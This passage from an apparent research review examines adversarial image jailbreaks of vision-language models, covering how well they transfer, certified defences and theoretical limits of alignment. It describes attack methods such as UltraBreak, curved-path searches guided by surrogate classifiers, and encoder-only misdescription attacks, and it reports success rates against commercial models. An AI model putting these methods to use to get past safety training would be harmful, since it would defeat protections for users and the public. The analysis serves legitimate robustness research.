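Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a picture may offer too many degrees of freedom. Their pictures had 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 brightness values, which allows about 10¹⁸⁹³⁹¹⁷ different pictures. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows about 10¹⁰⁴. Gradient descent can therefore find a picture that exploits peculiarities of the attacked model and has no effect on others. This would also explain why eight models together were as easy to break as one, since a picture that must work on all eight still has most of its freedom left.

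The large choice of inputs that makes an image attack easy may also confine it to the model it was made on. A search over text has far fewer inputs to choose from, and the suffixes found by Zou and colleagues did transfer to commercial models of 2023.

But pictures that fool image classifiers have similar freedom and often transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared over a hundred such attacks, using 224 by 224 pixel images and a budget of 16/255. Images made with a standard iterative attack on the classifier ResNet-50 fooled it 99.6 percent of the time, the similar network VGG-16 36.5 percent of the time, and a vision transformer 7.5 percent of the time. One of the better methods reached 84.6 percent on VGG-16 and 46.3 percent on the transformer. Freedom alone doesn't prevent transfer, although the attacker may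 need a method that avoids overfitting to the attacked network.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) offers a different explanation, based on how each model represents its input. Suppose one network turns every picture into two internal numbers and outputs the first. A second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs the one stored second. Both give the same output for any picture, so a picture that misleads one will mislead the other. But adding 1 to the number stored first raises the first network's output by 1 and doesn't change the second network's output.

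With more dimensions, the second network's representation could be any rotation of the first. Gupta and colleagues calculated the effect of taking the most damaging internal change of a given length for one network and applying it to a randomly rotated copy. The change is as likely to lower the second network's output as to raise it, and with *H* dimensions the average size of the effect is only about √(2/(π*H*)) of the original, or 1.2 percent for *H* = 4,096.

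They argue that a picture acts on a language model like such an internal change, because each model's projector arranges image vectors in its own way. To test this directly, they optimized soft prompts of 80 free vectors on one language model and fed them to others with embeddings of the same length, where they mostly had no effect. Soft prompts did transfer well among 13 fine-tuned versions of one small Llama 3 model, whose internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

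Gupta and colleagues also optimized a text suffix on two of the Prismatic models, and its success rate on others ranged from 0 to 100 percent. When they skipped the projector and optimized the image vectors directly against the language model, the attack also transferred, which suggests that the projector hinders transfer.

The mathematical argument has a gap because it assumes two networks that respond identically to every picture, while real models are trained to respond alike only to ordinary ones. The soft-prompt attacks also varied a lot between random starts. The two explanations are compatible in any case, because an attacker needs a lot of freedom in the picture to exploit one model's projector. Both suggest that a transferable picture should contain something that every model responds to in the same way.

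### Pictures designed to transfer

Cui and colleagues tried to produce such pictures with UltraBreak, the method behind their high success rate on Qwen2-VL. UltraBreak requires the picture to work after random shifts, rotations and changes of size, and penalizes sharp differences between neighboring pixels. These restrictions make good pictures harder to find, but UltraBreak makes the search easier by rewarding similar meaning instead of exact wording.

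The table shows success rates on 315 harmful requests for the source model and four others. The second row shows the effect of the attack's added instructions without an optimized picture.

| Input | Qwen2-VL (source) | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 18.4% | 22.9% | 14.3% | 80.3% | 46.0% |
| Instructions only | 15.9% | 51.1% | 12.4% | 92.1% | 7.6% |
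| Picture without restrictions | 89.8% | 49.2% | 27.3% | 83.8% | 47.6% |
| Picture with exact target | 72.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% | 85.7% | 60.3% |
| UltraBreak | 81.6% | 72.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 66.0% |

Without the restrictions, the image worked better on the model it was optimized on and worse on all the others, which is good evidence of overfitting. LLaVA complied with most requests anyway, so its results are weak evidence about transfer. Across the other three targets, the restrictions raised the average success rate from 41 to 66 percent.

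Across five target models, including Kimi-VL, UltraBreak beat the older gradient-based attacks on every set of requests:

| Requests | No attack | Qi and colleagues' picture | Older picture-and-text attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 40.6% | 41.5% | 20.0% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.1% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 58.5% |

Unrestricted pictures had no visible structure, but adding random shifts and rotations produced shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because most vision-language models learn to read text in images. FigStep, an earlier attack, exploits that ability without gradients by writing the harmful request into the picture as text. It averaged 66.5 percent on the SafeBench requests, not far below UltraBreak, but it needs a new picture for each request, while UltraBreak uses one for all.

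UltraBreak was less effective on commercial models. It raised the average success rate from 20.0 to 32.3 percent on three small ones, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The rate rose from 24 to 26 percent on GPT-5 and fell from 30 to 20 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages are consistent with a test of 50 requests, so the gain on GPT-5 would be one extra answer.

Cui and colleagues attribute this failure to the size of the targets. In their tests on open models, images made on a 7-billion-weight model generally transferred better than those made on a 2-billion-weight one, and larger targets were harder to break. Images made on a much larger model might therefore transfer better, but the team lacked the resources to test this. Stronger safety training in the commercial models could explain the failure equally well.

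*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent success rates on commercial models. Its attack images, made on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL, succeeded on 41.9 percent of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1 percent of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3 and 19.7 percent for FigStep.

The method uses the freedom that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for overfitting. For each request, it finds two pictures that work on the source model, then a curved path of pictures between them. In one test, all 21 pictures sampled along the curved path worked, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line. An attacker can then search the many working pictures on the curved path for ones that also work on other models.

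Zhang and colleagues guide that search with two small classifiers trained on the target's responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will answer at all, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. The attacker can compute gradients through these classifiers even when the target's weights are secret. In tests on the open model InternVL3.5, the attack's success rate fell from 70.0 to 39.3 percent without the first classifier and to 54.9 percent without the second. The method relies on queries to the target as well as transfer, and a provider might notice those queries.

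Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the two commercial models complied with the plain requests, so their results lack a baseline. Rates from other studies can't be used instead. Zhang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both took requests from MM-SafetyBench, but open models complied with about 5 percent of plain requests in one study and 35 percent in the other. The attack also makes a new picture for each request. Zhang and colleagues did make a universal picture, which worked on 34 of 40 requests to its source model and 22 of 40 to InternVL3.5, but they don't report testing it on a commercial model.

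### Misdescribing a picture

Some attacks try to make a model misread an image, for instance to get a forbidden photo past an automated moderator. These transfer more readily than attacks that try to make a model drop a refusal. The Attack-Bard pictures were made using open models but often misled GPT-4V. Cui and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Zhaoyi Li and others that reports success rates above 90 percent on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

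Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, showed how little of a model such an attack needs. They ignored the language model and attacked only the encoder. If *v*(*x*) is the encoder's output for picture *x*, a targeted attack looks for a slightly altered picture *x*′ that minimizes

‖*v*(*x*′) − *v*(*x*_target)‖²

where *x*_target shows what the attacker wants the model to see. In one example, a model described a barely altered photo of a tank as an ambulance. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value.

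Zini and colleagues tested both on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four open models. The first budget is about 13/255 and the second 51/255.

| Model | Untargeted, smaller budget | Targeted, smaller budget | Targeted, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision, 2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM, 7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

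Making a model misdescribe an image (an untargeted attack) was easy, but making it give a description the attacker chose (a targeted attack) was much harder. The targeted success rates come from random pairs of pictures, so an attacker who chose two similar ones would probably do better. The untargeted success rates may be somewhat too high, because a small language model judged whether two one-sentence descriptions differed, and two accurate descriptions of the same photo can also differ.

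The attack needed little compute because the encoders held only 1.6 to 18 percent of the models' weights. On Qwen2.5-VL, it took about 100 seconds per picture, while an attack through the whole model hadn't succeeded after 20 minutes.

Zini and colleagues needed the encoder's weights to make their attack image, and they left transfer between different designs to future work. But they point out that the same picture could be used against any system that relies on a public encoder. If a closed product uses an unmodified copy of the encoder, the altered picture of a tank produces the same ambulance-like vectors, and any projector trained on that encoder's output should pass them to the language model as an ambulance. This argument is weaker if the developers have retrained the encoder.

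Sharing an image encoder didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images transfer between models, which suggests why jailbreaking a model differs from making it misidentify a picture. Every useful model has to distinguish tanks from ambulances, so an attacker who wants a misidentification can aim for a meaning that all models share. But no ordinary picture means "stop refusing", and vectors that make one language model stop refusing may not work on another.

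Images optimized to dictate a model's exact words resemble jailbreak images in how poorly they transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Bailey and colleagues optimized such images on two models together but couldn't get them to transfer. An attacker can therefore mislead a closed model about a picture more easily than make it write a chosen sentence.

### When the attacker already has the weights

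Transfer matters less if the best open models are nearly as capable as the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of model capability. So even if a closed model resists transferred images, people who want forbidden answers may only have to wait a few months for an equally capable open model.

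But those people rarely need an attack image, because they can remove an open model's refusals directly. Some models hardly refuse anyway, because training a language model to accept images can erode its earlier safety training, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80 percent of Cui and colleagues' requests without any attack.

Someone who knows a model's weights but can't change the running model can still attack it with images. For example, if a company offers an open model as an online service, a user could optimize an image on a private copy and upload it. The service might resize or compress the image first, but Zhang and colleagues report that their images still worked after such changes.

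Transfer is useful to a third party who plants a picture for someone else's assistant to read. A picture optimized on the attacker's private copy of a model can also affect the victim's model, whereas retraining that copy changes only the copy. If the assistant runs an unmodified open model, the attacker doesn't have to rely on transfer and can aim for exact control, as Bailey and colleagues did with LLaVA.

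Companies often fine-tune an open model before building a product on it, and keep the new weights secret. Fine-tuning may not be enough to stop these attacks. Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts worked across versions of the same model with up to 800 steps of fine-tuning on different data, and Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures still partly worked on models trained with extra data. Longer training made the pictures less effective, and a different way of training the projector stopped them from working. But an attacker who obtains several models very similar to the product's can optimize a picture on all of them, the only approach that gave Schaeffer and colleagues strong transfer.

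## Whether multimodal robustness is harder in principle

The limits of today's attacks may not last, so developers deciding whether to accept images would want to know whether images make a model harder to secure in principle. "Harder" can mean that more inputs make the model misbehave, that attackers can find such inputs more easily, or that developers have more trouble ruling them out by training or proof. One can be true without the others. For example, a model could have many such inputs that no known search can find.

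### Whether more harmful inputs exist

Part of the answer needs no experiment. Let *h*(*t*, *m*) measure how harmful a model's answer is when it receives text *t* and picture *m*, and let "none" mean that the attacker sends no picture. Then

max over *t*, *m* of *h*(*t*, *m*) ≥ max over *t* of *h*(*t*, none)

because an attacker who may send a picture can also choose not to. The worst case over text and pictures is at least as bad as the worst case over text alone. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, use the same reasoning to show that a safety guarantee can only get weaker as the attacker's options grow. The argument doesn't depend on pictures being continuous, and it would hold for any added input, including longer texts.

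It is unclear how much image input worsens the worst case. If some text already makes a model comply fully, adding a picture can't make it comply more. This seems true of many open models, since the text search by Lian and colleagues succeeded on nearly every request. A picture adds more when the harm comes from combining it with text, a case that a text-only model never has to judge. Delattre and colleagues separated memes into captions and pictures, and kept 400 that a safety classifier called LLaVA-Guard judged harmless in each part but harmful together. In a broader test set of 1,680 examples, 7.5 percent were of this kind.

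The inequality also compares a model only with itself. It applies to MiniGPT-4 and Vicuna because MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged, so a text that breaks Vicuna also breaks MiniGPT-4 when no picture comes with it. Most developers change the language model's weights during multimodal training. This can erode refusals, or strengthen them if the developer adds safety training at the same stage, so a particular vision-language model may be safer than the text model it came from. However, the most robust achievable multimodal model cannot have a better worst case than the most robust achievable text model, though the two may be equally robust, because switching off the multimodal model's picture input would give a text model at least as robust.

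### What text prompts cannot do

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a difference between text prompts ("hard prompts") and soft prompts. In its setting, a task is a list of questions *x*ᵢ with required answers *y*ᵢ. The model's weights stay fixed, and the same prompt *P* goes before every question. The prompt solves the task if the average of −log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *P*, *x*ᵢ) is at most α. The prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the longest answer.

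Yu and colleagues show that for some sets of questions and some α, no transformer can solve the task for every possible list of answers, whatever polynomial limit applies. The proof constructs two questions for which the model's outputs converge as the prompt gets longer. Suppose the model gives the same probabilities after both questions, but the required answers differ. It cannot give both answers a probability above one half, so the average loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, and any stricter limit cannot be met. For contrast, they cite 2025 work by Hu and others showing that soft prompts can memorize any finite dataset.

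The negative result requires answers of unlimited length. But Yu and colleagues prove that if answers have a maximum length and no question is the beginning of another, someone who knows the questions in advance can build a transformer that can be prompted with text to give any list of answers. The two results also don't compare text and soft prompts on the same network, because the soft-prompt proofs allow changes to the embedding layer. Images may also be less powerful than soft prompts, because their vectors are bounded and subject to the upper limit that Meyer and colleagues proved.

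The theorem has little bearing on jailbreaks, since a jailbreaker wants the model to comply and doesn't need it to produce every conceivable list of answers. An attacker who wants the same sentence after every question may even benefit if the outputs become more alike. Exact control over a long output is more relevant. Yu and colleagues point out that short prompts can't produce every long answer, because there are fewer short prompts than long answers. This limit is much looser for images, which is consistent with Fort's law.

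### Whether errors lie near every picture

Another argument that adversarial images exist concerns small changes to an ordinary picture, which matter most when a third party wants to plant the altered picture. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't extremely small. Even if a model rarely makes errors, almost every picture might therefore be close to one that causes an error.

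Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). They trained networks to tell whether points in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but gradient search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

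They proved that such errors follow from the geometry. If a model classifies a share *p* of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. With 99 percent accuracy and 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33 / 22.4 ≈ 0.10. Reducing the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21. With the 150,528 dimensions of a MiniGPT-4 picture, the distance for 99 percent accuracy would be 0.006.

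The bound does not apply to a model with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose design suited the problem on unlimited data, and it learned a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. A network of the same design trained on only a million points still had adversarial examples. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes that a robust classifier for the two spheres is easy to build by hand, since it only has to measure a point's distance from the center.

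Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for pictures with brightness values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube with *n* dimensions. Take any classifier and a class to which it assigns at most half the cube. Then a random picture from that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of a picture with a different label, with probability at least

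1 − *U* · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes. *U* is the highest density of the class divided by the density of an even spread over the whole cube. If the class is spread evenly over half the cube, *U* is 2, and more than 99.9 percent of its pictures are within a distance of 1 of an error. A distance of 1 is tiny, since opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart for a MiniGPT-4 picture.

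But the conclusion depends on *U*. Suppose the pictures of a class use only half the range of each brightness value, so that *U* is 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸. The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 129, an average change of about 85/255 per value, which anyone would notice. Real photographs are much more concentrated, because neighboring pixels usually have similar values. The theorem therefore doesn't show that photographs have adversarial examples within the small budgets researchers use.

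Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions matters by itself, by enlarging small pictures of handwritten digits so that each pixel became a block of identical pixels. They proved that this doesn't make the problem fundamentally less robust, because the change needed to fool every classifier grows in proportion to the picture's length as a vector. Ordinary classifiers were easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but classifiers with adversarial training behaved as the theorem predicted. Small color photographs, with the same number of classes and about as many values per picture as the enlarged digits, were far easier to attack. They concluded that the variety in the pictures matters more than the number of dimensions.

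The same geometry can apply to refusals. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request when shown one in a million images of random noise. By another bound in the paper, 99 percent of noise images would then lie within a distance of 2.8 of one that makes the model comply. Nobody has measured what fraction of noise images have this effect on a real model. The distance also doesn't matter if a user can submit any image.

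Discrete inputs can be high-dimensional too. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a result for strings of *n* random bits, where an attacker who can flip on the order of √*n* bits can raise a classifier's error rate from 1 to 50 percent. For 10,000 bits, that is on the order of 100 flips. A long document also has many positions an attacker can change, although text isn't a string of random bits.

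*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) treats such bounds as a limit on every image classifier. But a theorem about every classifier must also cover people, and people still recognize photographs after changes of 4/255 per brightness value. People may have undiscovered weak spots, since nobody can run gradient descent through a person's visual system. Adversarial training gives firmer evidence against such a limit, because vision-language models with robust encoders keep most of their accuracy under attacks that ruin models with ordinary encoders. These results better fit the view in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, that the bound for spheres is a warning about geometry and probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

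### Whether harmful inputs are easier to find

Yu and colleagues also prove that finding a text prompt that solves a given task is NP-hard. No method can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. It turns any such list into a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when all the conditions can be met. The result holds even for a single question and answer.

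Worst cases over continuous inputs are just as hard as those over text, so worst-case hardness doesn't make text safer than pictures. Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for checking whether any input within a continuous range makes a network violate a stated property. A follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), explains that this problem is NP-complete. The networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which units pass their numbers on, the network becomes linear and easy to check, but *n* units allow 2ⁿ combinations. The networks that Katz and colleagues checked had 300 units each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids going through most of them, but it can't guarantee this in the worst case.

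Stored images are discrete, like text. Each brightness value has 256 levels, so an attacker looking for the best possible image is searching a finite set, as with text. The only practical difference is that neighboring brightness levels are close enough for gradients to stay useful.

NP-hardness also describes the hardest cases, which may not be the ones attackers face. Gilmer and colleagues point out that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, yet their gradient search found errors close to most points. For text, Chen, Wei and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). It optimizes against the model and its defense together, makes sure the model reads exactly the tokens used in the search, and doesn't use gradients.

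Gradients make image attacks efficient, but in one test by Chen and colleagues they made a text attack less successful. On Llama 3 8B behind a perplexity filter, the new attack, which chooses candidate tokens without gradients, succeeded on 88 percent of 50 requests within 100 steps and on 99.3 percent within 500. When they went back to choosing candidates with gradients, the 100-step rate fell to 42.7 percent, although three runs ranged from 4 to 82 percent. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the true rates are probably lower.

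In practice, attackers can therefore search image inputs more easily than text, but no theorem shows that this must remain true. For attacks that try to make a model comply with harmful requests, better text search methods have already removed much of the difference.

### What a proof of robustness covers

Adversarial training makes known attacks fail, but it doesn't guarantee that a stronger attack would fail too. It can also need more data than ordinary training. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* describes an artificial problem with *d* input values where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs at least on the order of √*d* examples. For a MiniGPT-4 picture, √*d* is 388, which is a substantial increase over one example but still a manageable number.

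A certificate goes further, because it proves that no change within a stated limit can alter a decision. The main method that works for large networks is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for the common version, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture, and add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every brightness value.
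2. Classify each copy and return the most common label.
3. Use the votes to calculate a probability *p* that the true share for this label exceeds with high confidence.
4. If *p* is above one half, no change shorter than *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the majority.

The method works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much, however irregular the network is. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

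The table shows what Cohen and colleagues could certify on ImageNet. The last column converts each radius into an equal change to every brightness value in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Radius | Provably correct within the radius | Correct on ordinary pictures | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
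| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

These proofs show that errors within these distances are avoidable for at least some photographs. But the distances are short. An attack that changes every value by 16/255 has a length of about 24, eight times the largest radius in the table. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also hide what the picture shows.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to models that write text. They kept the harmful request fixed, added noise to the picture, and had a second language model label each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, the certificate guarantees that most will stay harmless for every picture within the radius. On LLaVA-1.6, with requests from Qi and colleagues' study, the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. Using 100 noisy copies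 instead of 10,000 halved the radius, but took only 2.8 seconds on four GPUs.

The guarantee also depends on the second model, which judges the answers. Seferis and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds despite labeling errors at any rate below one half, but they assume that both kinds of error are equally common. Suppose the judge misses 20 percent of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If only 40 percent of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 52 percent as harmless, and with enough copies the method will wrongly certify that most answers are harmless.

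This kind of proof does not cover unrestricted jailbreak images. Two pictures of random noise at MiniGPT-4's resolution are typically about 158 apart, while the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify with σ = 0.5 is about 1.6, even if every vote agrees. More fundamentally, a certificate covers only the neighborhood of one picture, which the jailbreaker chooses. If the model complies when given that picture, smoothing may only certify that it would also comply when given the neighboring ones.

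### What can be proved for text

Text allows a very simple kind of robustness certificate. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents one called erase-and-check. If an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the defender removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on all 21 versions, including the full prompt. One version must be the original request, so if the filter flags the original as harmful, the defense also catches the attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guaranteed detection of 92 percent of harmful requests and let 97 percent of harmless prompts through.

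A defender cannot practically make a comparable list for an image. In an image with 150,528 brightness values, changing each by at most 1/255 allows up to 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions. Text loses this advantage when the attacker can insert tokens anywhere in the prompt. If a 50-token prompt includes up to five inserted tokens, the defender would have to check about 2.4 million versions.

Chen and colleagues instead smoothed text by replacing tokens at random and averaging a safety detector's decisions. With GPT-4o as the detector, they could guarantee detection despite changes to an average of 2.02 tokens anywhere in the prompt. With Llama 3 8B, they reached 6.41 tokens, but only for changes within a block at the end. These numbers can't be compared directly with a radius for pictures, because changing two tokens can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a picture changed by a distance of 1 usually looks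 the same.

Neither text method covers an attacker who rewrites the whole request. Erase-and-check works only if the filter detects the original harmful wording, and a guarantee for two changed tokens doesn't extend to a paraphrase. The proofs for images also don't cover an attacker who can change the input without limit.

Robustness is harder to guarantee when a model takes both text and images, because separate guarantees for each don't cover an attack on both. Delattre and colleagues show that such an attack can stay within both limits and still change the model's decision. They derived a joint certificate and used it to keep LLaVA-Guard from passing harmful memes. The noise in the image simplified the mathematics by smoothing out jumps that make text certificates awkward to compute.

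On 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful guarantee, the average guaranteed radius was 3.99 when the attacker could change only the picture. It fell to 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token, and to almost zero when the attacker could add a short phrase of five or more tokens.

These radii are larger than those for ImageNet largely because the defense blocks an input if even 0.0046 percent of its noisy copies look harmful. With σ = 1, an input has a radius of 3.9 if the classifier flags half of its noisy copies, while under majority voting it would have a radius of zero. The low threshold also makes the defense more likely to block harmless inputs.

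### Limits that hold for text alone

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary alignment training can't rule out misbehavior even when a model accepts only text. They describe the model's probabilities for text as a mixture

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

where *P*₋ behaves badly, *P*₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a behavior score between −1 and 1. *P*₋ must have an average score of at most some negative number γ after any prompt. Its sentences must also remain distinguishable from those of *P*₊, so that each one shifts the logarithm of the odds toward *P*₋ by at least β on average.

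The attacker writes sentences typical of *P*₋. As these accumulate, the bad part explains the text better and gains weight, until the model behaves almost entirely like it. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the average score below γ + ε. Even if α is only about one in ten trillion, with β = 5 and ε = 0.1 the attacker needs just seven sentences. Safety training that makes α smaller lengthens the prompt only logarithmically. Choosing the best of *n* answers adds log(*n*)/β sentences, or about 1.4 for 1,000 answers.

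To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and gave its sentences to the original model. After about three sentences, the original started to behave like the copy. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The copy is only a stand-in for *P*₋, because nobody can separate a real model into its parts. Disagreeable opinions are also a milder failure than instructions for a weapon.

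The theorem also assumes that part of the model stays bad after every prompt and remains recognizable sentence after sentence. This is a stronger condition than having a small chance of bad answers, which is nearly certain because a language model gives almost every text some positive probability. If a model's bad answers are scattered mistakes rather than a consistent pattern, it may have no such part for a prompt to bring out.
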